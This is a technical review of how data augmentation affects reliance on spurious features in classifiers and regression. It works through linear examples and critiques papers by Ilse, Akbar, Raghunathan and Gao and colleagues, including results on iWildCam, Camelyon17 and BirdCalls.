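If the mean augmentation changes the sign of the core feature for some inputs, Theorem 4 gives no bound. That is different from proving that the classifier fails. With unlimited data and a core feature that is independent of the others, both in the data and in how the augmentation alters it, the learned weight on it is

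θ̂_t = (1 − 2ν) · E[μ(x)_t · sgn(x_t)] / E[g(x)_t²]

The weight has the correct sign whenever the average of μ(x)_t · sgn(x_t) is positive. Augmentations that preserve the sign of x_t for every x meet this condition, but so do many that reverse it for some x.

For example, suppose an augmentation reverses the sign of a Gaussian core feature whenever its value is within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. This violates the condition for about 8% of examples, but survival falls by only about 1% because such small values contribute little to the average.

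Conversely, the learned weight can have the wrong sign even when most examples have the right one. If the augmentation reverses the feature only when it is more than one standard deviation from zero, about 68% of examples keep their sign. The other 32% have the largest values and outweigh them, so the learned weight is negative and about a fifth of the size it would have been without augmentation. A developer who finds some reversed signs should therefore check this average, weighted by the size of the displaced feature, before drawing conclusions about the classifier.

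### Spurious features fall outside the theorem

Theorems 3 and 4 don't cover spurious features, because they assume that the core feature is independent of all the others. Lin and colleagues expect that a slightly different model of the labels would let them relax this assumption, but don't prove it. Even then, the theorems would not cover a spurious correlation that reverses in deployment, since they are about error on the original distribution.

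An example with two features shows what can go wrong. Let y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature x₁ is y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the spurious feature x₂ is y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/4. In deployment, x₂ becomes −y plus the same kind of noise. With unlimited data, least squares gives x₂ four times the weight of x₁ because x₂ is less noisy in training.

Now suppose the augmentation multiplies x₁ by a positive constant in training and leaves x₂ unchanged. Every copy keeps the sign of x₁, and so does the mean. The table gives the share of wrong labels on the original inputs.

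| Change to x₁ in training | Weight on x₁ : weight on x₂ | Error before the reversal | Error after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 4 | 1.3% | 91.0% |
| Doubled | 1 : 8 | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| Quartered | 1 : 1 | 3.7% | 50.0% |

Doubling x₁ halves its learned weight, because a larger feature needs less weight to have the same effect on the prediction. In deployment x₁ returns to its ordinary size but keeps the smaller weight, so the spurious feature has more influence relative to x₁ than before. Quartering x₁ has the opposite effect and makes the two weights equal. After the reversal, the contributions of the two features cancel on average, so the model predicts no better than chance.

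All three versions preserve the sign of the core feature, but their errors after the reversal range from 50% to 95.5%. Rescaling matters here because x₂ is correlated with the label. If x₂ had no relation to the label, its weight would be zero with unlimited data, and multiplying x₁ by any positive number would leave every predicted class unchanged.

The error before the reversal does not reliably predict the error after it. Quartering gives the highest error on the original distribution and the lowest in deployment. Doubling raises the error on the original distribution by only 0.2 percentage points.

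Survival and contamination also don't determine the error in the usual way when features are correlated. In the unaugmented model, the ratio of survival to contamination is about 0.32, and the Gaussian formula converts this to an error of 40%. The actual error is 1.3% before the reversal and 91% after it. The formula assumes x₂ is equally likely to help or hurt, but x₂ almost always helps before the reversal and almost always hurts after it.

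### The sign of a value and the sign of a weight

Sign preservation requires μ(x)_t to have the same sign as x_t, the value of the core feature. This is separate from the sign of the learned weight θ̂_t, which determines whether survival is positive. The proof of Theorem 3 requires θ̂_t to be non-negative. In the model with independent features, sign preservation leads to a positive weight given enough data, but it may not when features are correlated.

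In the two-feature model, the core feature x₁ can get a negative weight even without augmentation if its noise is correlated with the noise in x₂, perhaps because the same lighting affects both. With a correlation of 0.8, least squares gives x₁ and x₂ weights in the proportion −1 to 4. x₁ still correlates positively with the label, but the model predicts better by using it to estimate the noise in x₂ and subtracting that estimate. The error is again 1.3% on the original distribution. After x₂ reverses, more than 99.9% of predictions are wrong, because both features now push the prediction towards the wrong class.

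Once a spurious feature is present, the error in deployment depends on how large the core weight is relative to the spurious one. A positive core weight is not enough to keep the error low. The weight on x₁ is positive in every row of the table above, including the row with an error of 95.5%.

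## When does augmentation reduce reliance on a spurious feature?

A spurious feature often predicts the label because a third factor influences both. Causal models represent that factor explicitly, which makes it possible to work out when augmentation weakens the correlation.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, describe the problem with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects:

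- A hidden confounder c influences both the domain d and the label y.
- The domain causes some of the features, h_d, such as colour and orientation.
- The label causes others, h_y, such as shape and texture.
- Together, h_d and h_y produce the input x.

In their example, the labels y are cow and camel, the domain d is the landscape, and the confounder c could be the country the photograph comes from. A photograph from Switzerland is more likely to show a cow and more likely to show a green pasture. The landscape doesn't cause the animal, but the path d ← c → y makes the two correlated, so h_d predicts y in the training data. A model trained to minimise average loss will probably use h_d along with h_y.

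An intervention sets a variable directly, regardless of what usually causes it. If a photographer moved cows and camels to landscapes chosen at random, the landscape would no longer carry any information about the animal. Intervening on h_d would also work, for example by spreading sand over a pasture. But both interventions have to happen before anyone takes the photograph, which is rarely practical.

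Ilse and colleagues propose augmentation as a substitute. If a developer randomly changes the colours in each photograph, the result should resemble photographs of scenes whose colours really were randomised. They call the condition for this "intervention-augmentation equivariance":

aug(f_X(h_d, h_y)) = f_X(do(h_d), h_y)

Here f_X is the process that turns features into an image, and do(h_d) replaces h_d with a randomly perturbed version. The left side alters the finished image, while the right side alters the scene before f_X produces the image. The two match only if the augmentation corresponds to a possible change in h_d and leaves h_y unchanged. Rotation can satisfy this condition for aerial photographs, but not for the digits 6 and 9.

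A small perturbation of the spurious feature only weakens its correlation with the label. For example, if augmentation slightly changes the shade of green in every pasture, a model can still tell pastures from deserts.

### Selecting augmentations by domain accuracy

Ilse and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing augmentations, which requires a domain label for every training example. They start with ten candidates: changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shear, and vertical and horizontal flips.

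1. Split the data from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each candidate, train a classifier to predict the domain from the input, applying that augmentation to the training images. Record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Select the candidate with the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

The reasoning is that if an augmentation makes the domain hard to predict, it has removed information about the domain from the image. The developer then trains the real classifier with the selected augmentations. Ilse and colleagues report that this method consistently beat the others they compared on three benchmarks.

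The procedure does not check how an augmentation affects the label. Blanking out every image would make the domain unpredictable, so the result depends heavily on a sensible list of candidate augmentations. Because the domain and label are correlated, h_y also helps to predict the domain. For example, a camel makes a desert more likely, so an augmentation that obscures the animal can lower domain accuracy.

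One possible safeguard is to measure a classifier's accuracy within a single domain. In the graph, h_d carries no information about y once d is fixed, so a drop in that accuracy would suggest that the augmentation has damaged h_y.

Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that an augmentation may miss part of h_d or alter some of h_y, and that developers usually can't check for either problem. They argue that the augmentation can still help if it removes more of the misleading signal in h_d than of the useful signal in h_y.

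### A linear model with a hidden confounder

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, analyse numerical prediction in a model where the features cause the outcome, rather than the label causing the features:

X = κτᵀY + TᵀC + σN_X

Y = fᵀX + κεᵀC + σN_Y

C is the hidden confounder, N_X and N_Y are noise, and all three are Gaussian with mean zero. The vector f contains the true weights, and κ controls the strength of the confounding. The term with τ, which can be zero, lets the outcome affect the features in return, as demand and price affect each other.

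The residual ξ is the part of Y that does not come from fᵀX. Least squares recovers f only if the residual is uncorrelated with the features. Here C contributes to both, so the learned weights include some of its effect, and collecting more data does not remove the error.

The augmentation adds Gaussian noise of strength γ:

GX = X + γΓᵀG

Akbar and colleagues require the augmentation to be outcome-invariant, meaning that fᵀ(GX) = fᵀX for every input. The noise it adds can therefore only move the input in directions where f has zero weight. Under this condition, the augmented data have the same distribution as data generated by intervening to add that noise to X.

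They measure error by the causal excess risk:

CER(h) = (h − f)ᵀ Σ_X (h − f)

Causal excess risk is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true effect of the features, when the inputs keep their original covariance Σ_X but no longer depend on the confounder. According to Theorem 3, if data is unlimited, training with an outcome-invariant augmentation never gives a higher causal excess risk than training without it.

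To see why, let b be the covariance between the features and the residual, and let A be the covariance of the added noise. Least squares then gives

without augmentation: h = f + Σ_X⁻¹b

with augmentation: h = f + (Σ_X + A)⁻¹b

The added noise is independent of the residual, so b stays the same. A acts as a ridge penalty on the augmented directions and pulls their weights towards zero, which is their true value.

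A two-feature example shows how much augmentation can reduce reliance on a spurious feature. Let x₁ = C + N₁, x₂ = C + N₂ and y = x₁ + C + noise, where C, N₁ and N₂ are independent with variance 1. The true weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, so x₁ is the core feature and x₂ is spurious. The augmentation adds noise of variance v to x₂.

| Noise variance v | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Causal excess risk |
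|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.14 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 0.504 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 0 | 0.500 |

With enough noise, the model stops using x₂. But x₁ also depends on the confounder, and the augmentation can't change x₁ without changing the outcome. As the weight on x₂ falls, the model uses x₁ to capture some of the confounder's effect, which moves the weight on x₁ further from its true value of 1. The total error still falls, but only by a quarter.

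### Which directions the augmentation has to perturb

According to Theorem 3, augmentation leaves the causal excess risk unchanged if and only if E[GX | G] is orthogonal to E[X | ξ], and lowers it otherwise. In the formulas above, the orthogonality condition is Ab = 0, which means the augmentation perturbs only directions uncorrelated with the residual.

The inequality in the theorem is correct, but this condition for equality seems to be right only when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The proof's algebra gives AΣ_X⁻¹b = 0 instead. Σ_X⁻¹b is the error in the unaugmented weights, and the true weights in the augmented directions are zero, so equality holds when the unaugmented model puts no weight on those directions.

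The two conditions can conflict. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6. Suppose also that x₁ has a covariance of 0.4 with the residual and x₂ has none. The unaugmented model gives x₂ a weight of −0.375, because subtracting some of x₂ helps isolate the confounder's contribution to x₁. Strong noise on x₂ removes this weight and reduces the causal excess risk from 0.25 to 0.16, although the published condition implies that adding noise to x₂ doesn't help. Conversely, if x₂ is correlated with the residual only through x₁, the unaugmented model already gives it no weight, so augmentation changes nothing.

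Given the corrected condition, one can check an augmentation by training a model without it and then applying it to the model's inputs. If the predictions don't change, the augmentation can't reduce the confounding in this linear setting. If they do change, the model may be relying on a spurious feature, or the augmentation may be altering a core one. Telling these apart requires knowledge of the task.

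Akbar and colleagues agree that developers may need such knowledge to design a targeted augmentation, which randomises spurious features and preserves core ones. Without it, they suggest applying every available outcome-invariant augmentation in the hope that some will affect spurious features, reasoning that the rest should do no harm.

### Worst-case augmentation with IV-like regression

Economists often deal with hidden confounders by using an instrumental variable, a source of variation in X that is unrelated to the confounder and affects Y only through X. For example, a change in cigarette tax might serve as an instrument for the effect of smoking on health. Using only the variation in X that comes from the instrument, one can estimate the effect of X without the confounder's influence.

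The random draws G that determine an augmentation have some of the properties of an instrumental variable, since the developer generates them independently of everything else. But an instrument must also be informative about Y, and an outcome-invariant augmentation has no effect on Y. Standard instrumental-variable regression then has many solutions, because any weights that are zero along the augmented directions fit equally well.

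Akbar and colleagues call such variables "IV-like" and choose among the solutions by adding the ordinary loss on augmented data:

IV-like risk = instrumental-variable risk + α · ordinary risk

A proof for the linear Gaussian model shows that minimising this objective also minimises the worst-case loss over augmentations whose noise covariance is at most 1 + 1/α times the original, and that the causal excess risk is never higher than with ordinary augmentation.

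Their formula implies that, with unlimited data, IV-like regression gives the same weights as ordinary augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/α. In the two-feature example, IV-like regression with v = 2 and α = 1/3 matches ordinary augmentation with v = 8. For a linear model, then, the developer could get the same result by increasing the noise variance.

### Simulations and experiments

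The simulations use 32 features and 2,048 samples, with 25 trials for each plotted point. Akbar and colleagues kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so the extra copies can't explain any improvement. They report a normalised score:

nCER(h) = CER(h) / (CER(h) + CER(h₀))

where h₀ ignores the features and always predicts the mean. The score is 0 for the true weights and 0.5 for h₀.

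Without augmentation, the error increased with stronger confounding. Ordinary augmentation reduced the error and IV-like regression reduced it further, while standard instrumental-variable regression was unstable. In theory, the smallest possible α is best with unlimited data, but intermediate values did best in these finite samples. Stronger augmentation also helped, but IV-like regression added little to augmentation alone when the noise was very weak or very strong.

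The design gives augmentation a large advantage. The noise covers all 31 directions in which the true weights are zero, and those directions determine the true weight vector except for its length and sign. A second version kept each direction with a probability of only two thirds and gave similar results, which is more reassuring.

The optical-device experiment uses physical measurements with a known confounder. A laptop screen shows 3 × 3 pixel images to a webcam, which records X, and to a photodiode, whose voltage is Y. The hidden confounder controls two LEDs, one shining on the webcam and the other on the photodiode. To estimate the true effect of the image, the researchers include the confounder in a regression, then remove its contribution. The table gives average normalised scores over 12 datasets, with standard errors of roughly 0.08 or 0.09.

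| Augmentation | No augmentation | Ordinary augmentation | Best of three IV-like versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.619 |
| Random pixel permutations | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| All of these | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509 |

Every augmentation improved on plain training. The evidence that IV-like regression improves on ordinary augmentation is weaker. Akbar and colleagues conclude that it dominates, but it is noticeably ahead only with Gaussian noise, and that difference is within the margin of error. With rotations and flips, invariant causal prediction, an older method that looks for features whose relation to the outcome stays stable, scored 0.544 and beat both IV-like regression and ordinary augmentation.

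None of these averages is better than 0.5, the score of a model that ignores the image. When a model starts out this bad, shrinking all its weights towards zero is enough to improve its score. The Gaussian noise in this experiment has covariance Σ_X/10, which in a linear model divides every weight, core and spurious, by 1.1. (This is only approximate here, because most of the fitted models were quadratic.) The noise is also not outcome-invariant, because changing pixel brightness changes the voltage. The improvement with pixel permutations is better evidence for the theory, because permutations keep the total amount of light the same.

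The third experiment uses Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that recognised every digit correctly would score only 75%. Colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, depending on the subset, and 10% of the time in the test. A model that relies on colour alone therefore scores above 75% in training but gets 90% of the test wrong.

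Akbar and colleagues trained a small neural network with slight random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. Augmentation improved test performance substantially, and IV-like regression with α chosen by cross-validation did best overall. The spurious feature was colour, and shifting the hue changes colour, which makes the improvement less surprising. Akbar and colleagues, however, say that the augmentations don't directly manipulate colour.

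### Changes in the test inputs and imperfect invariance

Theorem 3 does not guarantee that an outcome-invariant augmentation is safe under distribution shift, because it assumes that the test inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs. In the two-feature example, suppose the test features are uncorrelated with variance 1. The error is then 0.222 without augmentation, 0.204 at v = 2, 0.227 at v = 8, and 0.25 with unlimited noise. Strong augmentation is worse than none here, even though it is outcome-invariant and the data are unlimited. It removes the error in the weight on x₂ but increases the error in the weight on x₁, and the second effect is larger when the test features are uncorrelated.

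In the simulations and the optical-device study, Akbar and colleagues calculate the error as if the test features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, so Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee the improvements they found.

The theorem also requires exact invariance. If the example instead adds noise with variance 2 to the core feature x₁, the weights become 0.57 on x₁ and 0.71 on x₂. The causal excess risk rises from 0.667 to 0.776, and it approaches 2 as the noise increases. Akbar and colleagues leave approximate invariance to future work, though few augmentations of real photographs or sentences are likely to be exactly invariant.

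### Few examples and many features

Theorem 3 assumes unlimited data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that when data are limited, an augmentation can raise the error even if every copy has the correct label. In the paper's setting, the outcome is exactly xᵀθ*, with no confounder or noise. The model is overparameterised, and training picks the smallest-norm weights that fit the data perfectly.

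Their worked example has three features and one training example, x = (0, 0, 1). The true weights are (1, 0, 1), so the label is 1. Training without augmentation gives the weights (0, 0, 1), because the first two features are zero in the only example. Augmentation adds the copy (1, 1, 0), which is label-consistent because its true label is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

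The augmented model has learned part of the first weight, but it has also put a weight of 0.5 on the second feature, which has no effect on the outcome. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the features vary. If they are uncorrelated, with variances λ₁ and λ₂ for the first two, the mean squared errors are

without augmentation: λ₁

with augmentation: (λ₁ + λ₂)/4

so augmentation does harm whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. For λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75.

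In the same example, whether augmentation is "never worse" depends on the amount of data. Moving an input along (1, 1, −1) never changes its true value, so random noise in that direction is outcome-invariant in Akbar and colleagues' sense. Adding this noise to the single training example also gives the weights (0.5, 0.5, 1). With a second training example in general position, the augmented model recovers the true weights exactly, while the unaugmented model needs a third. The augmentation therefore hurts with one training example, helps with two, and makes no difference with three or more.

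Raghunathan and colleagues derive a general formula for the change. Let v be the part of the true weights that the model learns only because of the added copies, and let w be the part it still misses. Then

error without augmentation − error with augmentation = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term, the benefit of learning v, is never negative. The second can be negative because learning in one direction can increase the model's errors in another. In the worked case, v is (0.5, 0.5) and w is (0.5, −0.5) on the first two features. The terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and their sum of −1.75 corresponds to the increase of 1.75.

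They prove that augmentation can't raise the error in any of these three situations:

- The features are uncorrelated with variance 1.
- The original and augmented examples together span the whole space.
- There is only one added example, and it is an eigenvector of the feature covariance.

With enough varied data, the second condition holds, which is why the problem disappears in the unlimited-data setting of Theorem 3.

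A curve-fitting problem illustrates the mechanism. The true function is a staircase, and most of the data lie on a few of its steps. A smooth curve through a few original points is nearly a straight line and follows the overall trend well. Adding slightly shifted copies of these points forces the curve to be flat around each one. The smoothest curve that does so fits the steps better but has large errors where data are sparse.

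Neural networks show a similar pattern in the team's experiments on CIFAR-10, which used adversarial training. This method augments each image with the tiny pixel changes that most mislead the current model. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the drop was smaller with larger training sets. This is consistent with the linear account but doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. The effect also depends on the type of augmentation. In a separate comparison, random rotations and translations raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%.

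Raghunathan and colleagues propose robust self-training as a remedy. The developer first trains a model without augmentation and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a second model, with augmentation, on the original and newly labelled data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's error is never higher than the first's. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, robust self-training raised the accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%.

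But the method keeps the second model close to the first, which may be a disadvantage when the first relies on spurious features. The proof doesn't cover that case because it assumes no confounding. If the augmentation doesn't disturb a spurious feature that the first model relies on, the second model would probably learn to rely on it too, because it trains on the first model's labels.

### Group-invariant augmentation

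Lin and colleagues also find that augmentation that preserves the distribution of the inputs can do badly in overparameterised regression, although one might expect extra data from the right distribution to be harmless. Researchers often model such augmentations as group-invariant, meaning that the alterations form a mathematical group, like the rotations of an image, and the altered copies have the same distribution as the originals.

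However, these augmentations tend to "isotropize" the data, making every feature appear equally important during training. Consider the earlier example g(x) = (x + x′)/√2, where x′ is a fresh draw. The mean copy has covariance Σ/2, and the copies vary around their mean with the same covariance. The ratio λ^aug, which measures how clearly each feature survives the augmentation, is therefore exactly 1 for every feature.

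Minimum-norm regression without augmentation depends on those differences. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to explain the labels, so the procedure favours it. Suppose there are 100 training examples and 10,000 independent features, the labels have no noise, and the core feature has 10,000 times the variance of each other feature. Without augmentation, the regression recovers about 99% of the core feature's weight. With the averaging augmentation, it recovers about 1.4%, and the model does hardly better than one that always predicts zero.

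This is consistent with Theorem 3, because averaging x with x′ changes the true outcome while keeping the old label. An augmentation can have group invariance in this sense, which concerns the distribution of inputs, without outcome invariance, which concerns the function that produces the outcome, and vice versa. The harm also isn't universal. Lin and colleagues cite studies of invariant kernel methods, a class of nonlinear models, in which building in an invariance improved performance in some settings and worsened it in others.

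## Which features must augmentation leave unchanged?

Randomising every feature that differs between domains would remove the spurious ones, but it can also remove useful information. Each wildlife camera has its own background, and most of its details are irrelevant to the species. But the background also shows the habitat, and an elephant is far more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, study which features that vary between domains an augmentation should change.

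### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues classify features by whether they help predict the label across all domains and whether their distribution varies between domains.

| | Varies between domains | Same in every domain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label | Robust domain-dependent feature, such as habitat | Object feature, such as the animal's shape |
| Unrelated to the label | Spurious domain-dependent feature, such as the particular trees in view | Noise feature, such as the direction the animal faces |

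Both features in the top row are core features because their relation to the label holds in deployment. Ilse and colleagues state their causal condition for a graph in which the domain's effects carry no information about the label once the domain is fixed. The condition therefore does not cover a feature like habitat that a model should keep using.

The classification leads to three types of augmentation, all of which keep the original label:

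- Generic augmentation changes only noise features, for example by mirroring the photograph.
- Domain-invariant augmentation randomises all domain-dependent features, including habitat.
- Targeted augmentation randomises the spurious domain-dependent features and leaves the robust ones alone.

An augmentation can fit more than one type. Random colour changes, for instance, are a standard generic augmentation, but they also alter colours that differ between cameras.

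### How a few domains create a spurious correlation

In the linear model that Gao and colleagues analyse, each domain d has a vector of attributes μ(d), which nature draws once from a Gaussian distribution with variance τ² in each direction. Of the p_dom attributes, p_robust affect the outcome and the rest are spurious. Every example from the domain shows these attributes with added Gaussian noise of variance σ². The outcome is

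y = β_obj·x_obj + β_robust·μ_robust(d) + noise

The spurious attributes are independent of the outcome across all possible domains. But the training data come from only D domains, and when D is small, the spurious attributes will correlate with the robust ones by chance. More examples from the same domains can't remove this correlation, because each domain supplies only one combination of attributes.

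Suppose there are two training cameras, one in a forest with a rock in view and one in a savanna with no rock. Let forest and rock equal 1, savanna and no rock equal −1, and the outcome equal the habitat value. With σ² = 0.1 and unlimited photographs, least squares gives the weights below. The last two columns show the average prediction at two new forest cameras, where the true outcome is 1.

| Augmentation | Weight on habitat | Weight on rock | Forest with rock | Forest without rock |
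|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or generic | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Domain-invariant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Without augmentation, the model divides its weight equally between habitat and rock, because the two always agree in training. Mirroring the photographs doesn't change this. Domain-invariant augmentation removes the rock's influence and the habitat's too, so the model predicts zero everywhere. Targeted augmentation removes only the rock's. (The habitat weight stays below 1 because the model sees a noisy version of the habitat.)

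### Error and the number of training domains

Gao and colleagues measure the expected excess error, which is how much higher the mean squared error on new domains is than that of the best possible linear model. They assume unlimited examples from each training domain and average over random draws of the D domains. Their results are easier to compare with the shorthand

V = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²), where γ² = τ²/σ²

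V is the variation in the outcome that the best model explains using robust domain-dependent features. The ratio γ² is above 1 when examples from one domain resemble each other more than they resemble examples from other domains, which Gao and colleagues consider typical.

| Augmentation | Expected excess error | With 250 training domains |
|---|---|---|
| None (Theorem 1) | At least V(1 − D/p_dom), if D < p_dom | At least 0.50V |
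| Generic (Corollary 1) | Same as none | At least 0.50V |
| Domain-invariant (Theorem 4) | Exactly V, for every D | V |
| Targeted (Theorem 2) | Of the order of V·log(D)/D or less, for large enough D | At most 0.034V |

The last column uses the values from the team's simulations: γ² = 10, 5 robust attributes and 500 spurious ones. The full bound for targeted augmentation is

V · [1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) log(4D·p_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]

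for any r between 0 and 1, provided that D exceeds 2(p_robust + 2) log(4D·p_robust)/(1 − r)². The figure in the table takes r = 0.3.

The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the fact that training data from D domains vary between domains in at most D of the p_dom directions. In the other directions, the model learns nothing about the true weights, and its error is as large as if it ignored those features. Generic augmentation doesn't add any directions, since it produces new examples from the same domains. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 spurious attributes from the problem, so the training domains have to cover only 5 directions instead of 505. The error bound for targeted augmentation therefore depends on p_robust and falls quickly as D grows, while the lower bound without augmentation falls only linearly.

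Gao and colleagues note that the error for domain-invariant augmentation is higher than their lower bound for the error without augmentation. The actual error without augmentation could be well above that bound, but their formula for the error in each direction allows a direct comparison. When γ² is above 1, each direction contributes at most as much to the unaugmented model's error as it does to V. In this model with unlimited examples, full domain invariance is therefore never better than no augmentation, whichever domains are in the training set.

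Theorem 3 gives conditions under which targeted augmentation is certain to have a lower expected error than no augmentation. The number of robust attributes has to be small relative to p_dom, and the number of domains has to satisfy

4γ⁴(p_robust + 2) log(2p_dom)/(γ² − 1)² < D < p_dom − 4(p_robust + 2) log(2p_dom)

For the values above, this range is only 240 to 311 domains. The simulations also showed a substantial advantage outside it, so the range is narrow more because the proof is loose than because the method is limited.

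In simulations with 100,000 examples in total, generic augmentation was no better than none. With 5,000 it helped, because it stopped the model from memorising examples by their noise features, but with fewer than 1,000 domains its error was still well above that of targeted augmentation. Domain-invariant augmentation also beat no augmentation with 5,000 examples when there were few domains, but fell behind as the number of domains grew.

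When D was small, targeted augmentation had slightly higher error than no augmentation on new examples from the training domains, because the spurious features help identify those domains.

### Experiments on camera traps, tumour slides and bird calls

Gao and colleagues then tested targeted augmentation with neural networks on three datasets. They used knowledge of the task to choose each augmentation, and took the one for tumour slides from earlier work.

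In iWildCam, the task is to identify the species in photographs from cameras that were not in the training set. The dataset has 182 classes, 243 training cameras and 129,809 training images, of which 48,021 show no animal. The Copy-Paste (Same Y) augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photograph from a training camera that has also recorded that species. This changes the rocks and trees but roughly preserves the habitat. It uses only real backgrounds, unlike later methods that generate them.

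The task in Camelyon17 is to tell whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. The training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another. Hospitals stain their slides slightly differently, and average colour differs between the two classes in the training data, even though every hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. The Stain Color Jitter augmentation converts each pixel into amounts of the dyes, multiplies these by random factors within 10% of 1, adds a small random shift and converts the result back into an image. It doesn't change the shape of the cells. Shape also varies between hospitals, because one of them had more patients with later-stage cancer, but it is direct evidence of a tumour.

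The task in *BirdCalls* is to identify a bird from a five-second recording. Gao and colleagues assembled the dataset from public recordings of 31 species in Hawaii, the north-eastern United States and the south-western Amazon, with an extra class for recordings without a bird. Nine microphones supply the training data and three others the test data. The augmentation pastes the call onto a birdless recording from the same region, so that regional sounds such as insects are kept. It also varies the colours of the spectrogram to imitate different microphone settings.

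The table gives results on the new domains. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Macro F1 averages it over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

| Dataset and measure | No augmentation | Best competing method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.2% | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.2% | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 27.8% | 31.8% | 37.8% |

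RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image changes, was the best competing method on iWildCam and Camelyon17. On BirdCalls, the best was a random filter that removes high or low frequencies. Methods that change the training objective to encourage domain invariance scored about the same as no augmentation or worse on all three datasets. Some generic augmentations also lowered performance, such as SpecAugment, which blanks out strips of a spectrogram and reduced the BirdCalls score to 22.8%, and CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another and reduced Camelyon17 accuracy to 60.9%. Gao and colleagues suggest that these methods may damage core features, for example by mixing the cells of two patches.

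The BirdCalls team also checked that recordings from the new microphones weren't simply harder to classify. On a subset of the test recordings, a model trained on other recordings from the three new microphones had a macro F1 of 51.9%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on recordings from the original nine.

### How much does preserving habitat matter?

To measure the value of habitat separately, Gao and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with backgrounds from anywhere in the training set.

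| Source of new background | iWildCam, macro F1 | BirdCalls, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Any camera or region | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| Camera that has seen the species, or same region | 36.5% | 37.8% |

Preserving habitat added 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. The BirdCalls gain appeared only with new microphones. With familiar microphones, the scores were 76.0% when augmentation used any region and 75.6% when it used the same region.

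However, pasting onto any background gave most of the improvement over no augmentation (4.5 of the 6.3 points on iWildCam and 5.9 of the 10 points on BirdCalls), and it beat the best generic augmentation on both. This is much better than Theorem 4 would suggest. The experiments differ from the theorem in at least two ways. They had limited data, and the developers augmented each example with a probability of 50% to 90%, so the models still saw some animals in their original habitat.

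Camelyon17 had no similar comparison. The 15-point improvement over RandAugment shows that the stain was a serious problem, but it does not show how much of the gain depended on leaving cell shape unchanged.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether Copy-Paste (Same Y) preserves habitat. They used approximate coordinates, available for about half the locations, to paste animals only onto backgrounds from the same country. The macro F1 was 36.7%, almost the same as with Copy-Paste (Same Y).

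The species rule works less well when few cameras have recorded a species. If only one has, every new background comes from that camera, and a distinctive rock in its view will still predict the species. Macro F1 weights rare species as heavily as common ones, so this could limit the improvement.

Whether habitat is a core feature also depends on where the model will be used. Gao and colleagues think animals are very unlikely to swap between Kenya and Guatemala, and their theory assumes new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains. For zoo photographs, or for a species spreading into new territory, habitat could be misleading, and the augmentation that uses backgrounds from anywhere might be safer.

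### Where the benchmarks stand now

In 2023, Gao and colleagues reported 36.5% on iWildCam and 90.5% on Camelyon17 as the best results to date, using fairly small networks. Models with broader pretraining do better. When the team fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, it scored 43.5% on iWildCam without augmentation and 45.5% with it, and 96.0% and 97.1% on Camelyon17. Switching to CLIP helped more than targeted augmentation did, but augmentation still improved CLIP's results.

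The current records are uncertain. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a page that collects published results, lists a top result of 46.0% from a CLIP fine-tuning method called FLYP, which it dates to December 2022. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* is evidently incomplete, because its top result, 95.4% from 2024, is lower than the 97.1% from 2023.

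Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP does poorly on iWildCam before fine-tuning and much better afterward. For Camelyon17, *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) trains its classifiers on features from an existing pathology model and does not present the results as a standard benchmark entry.

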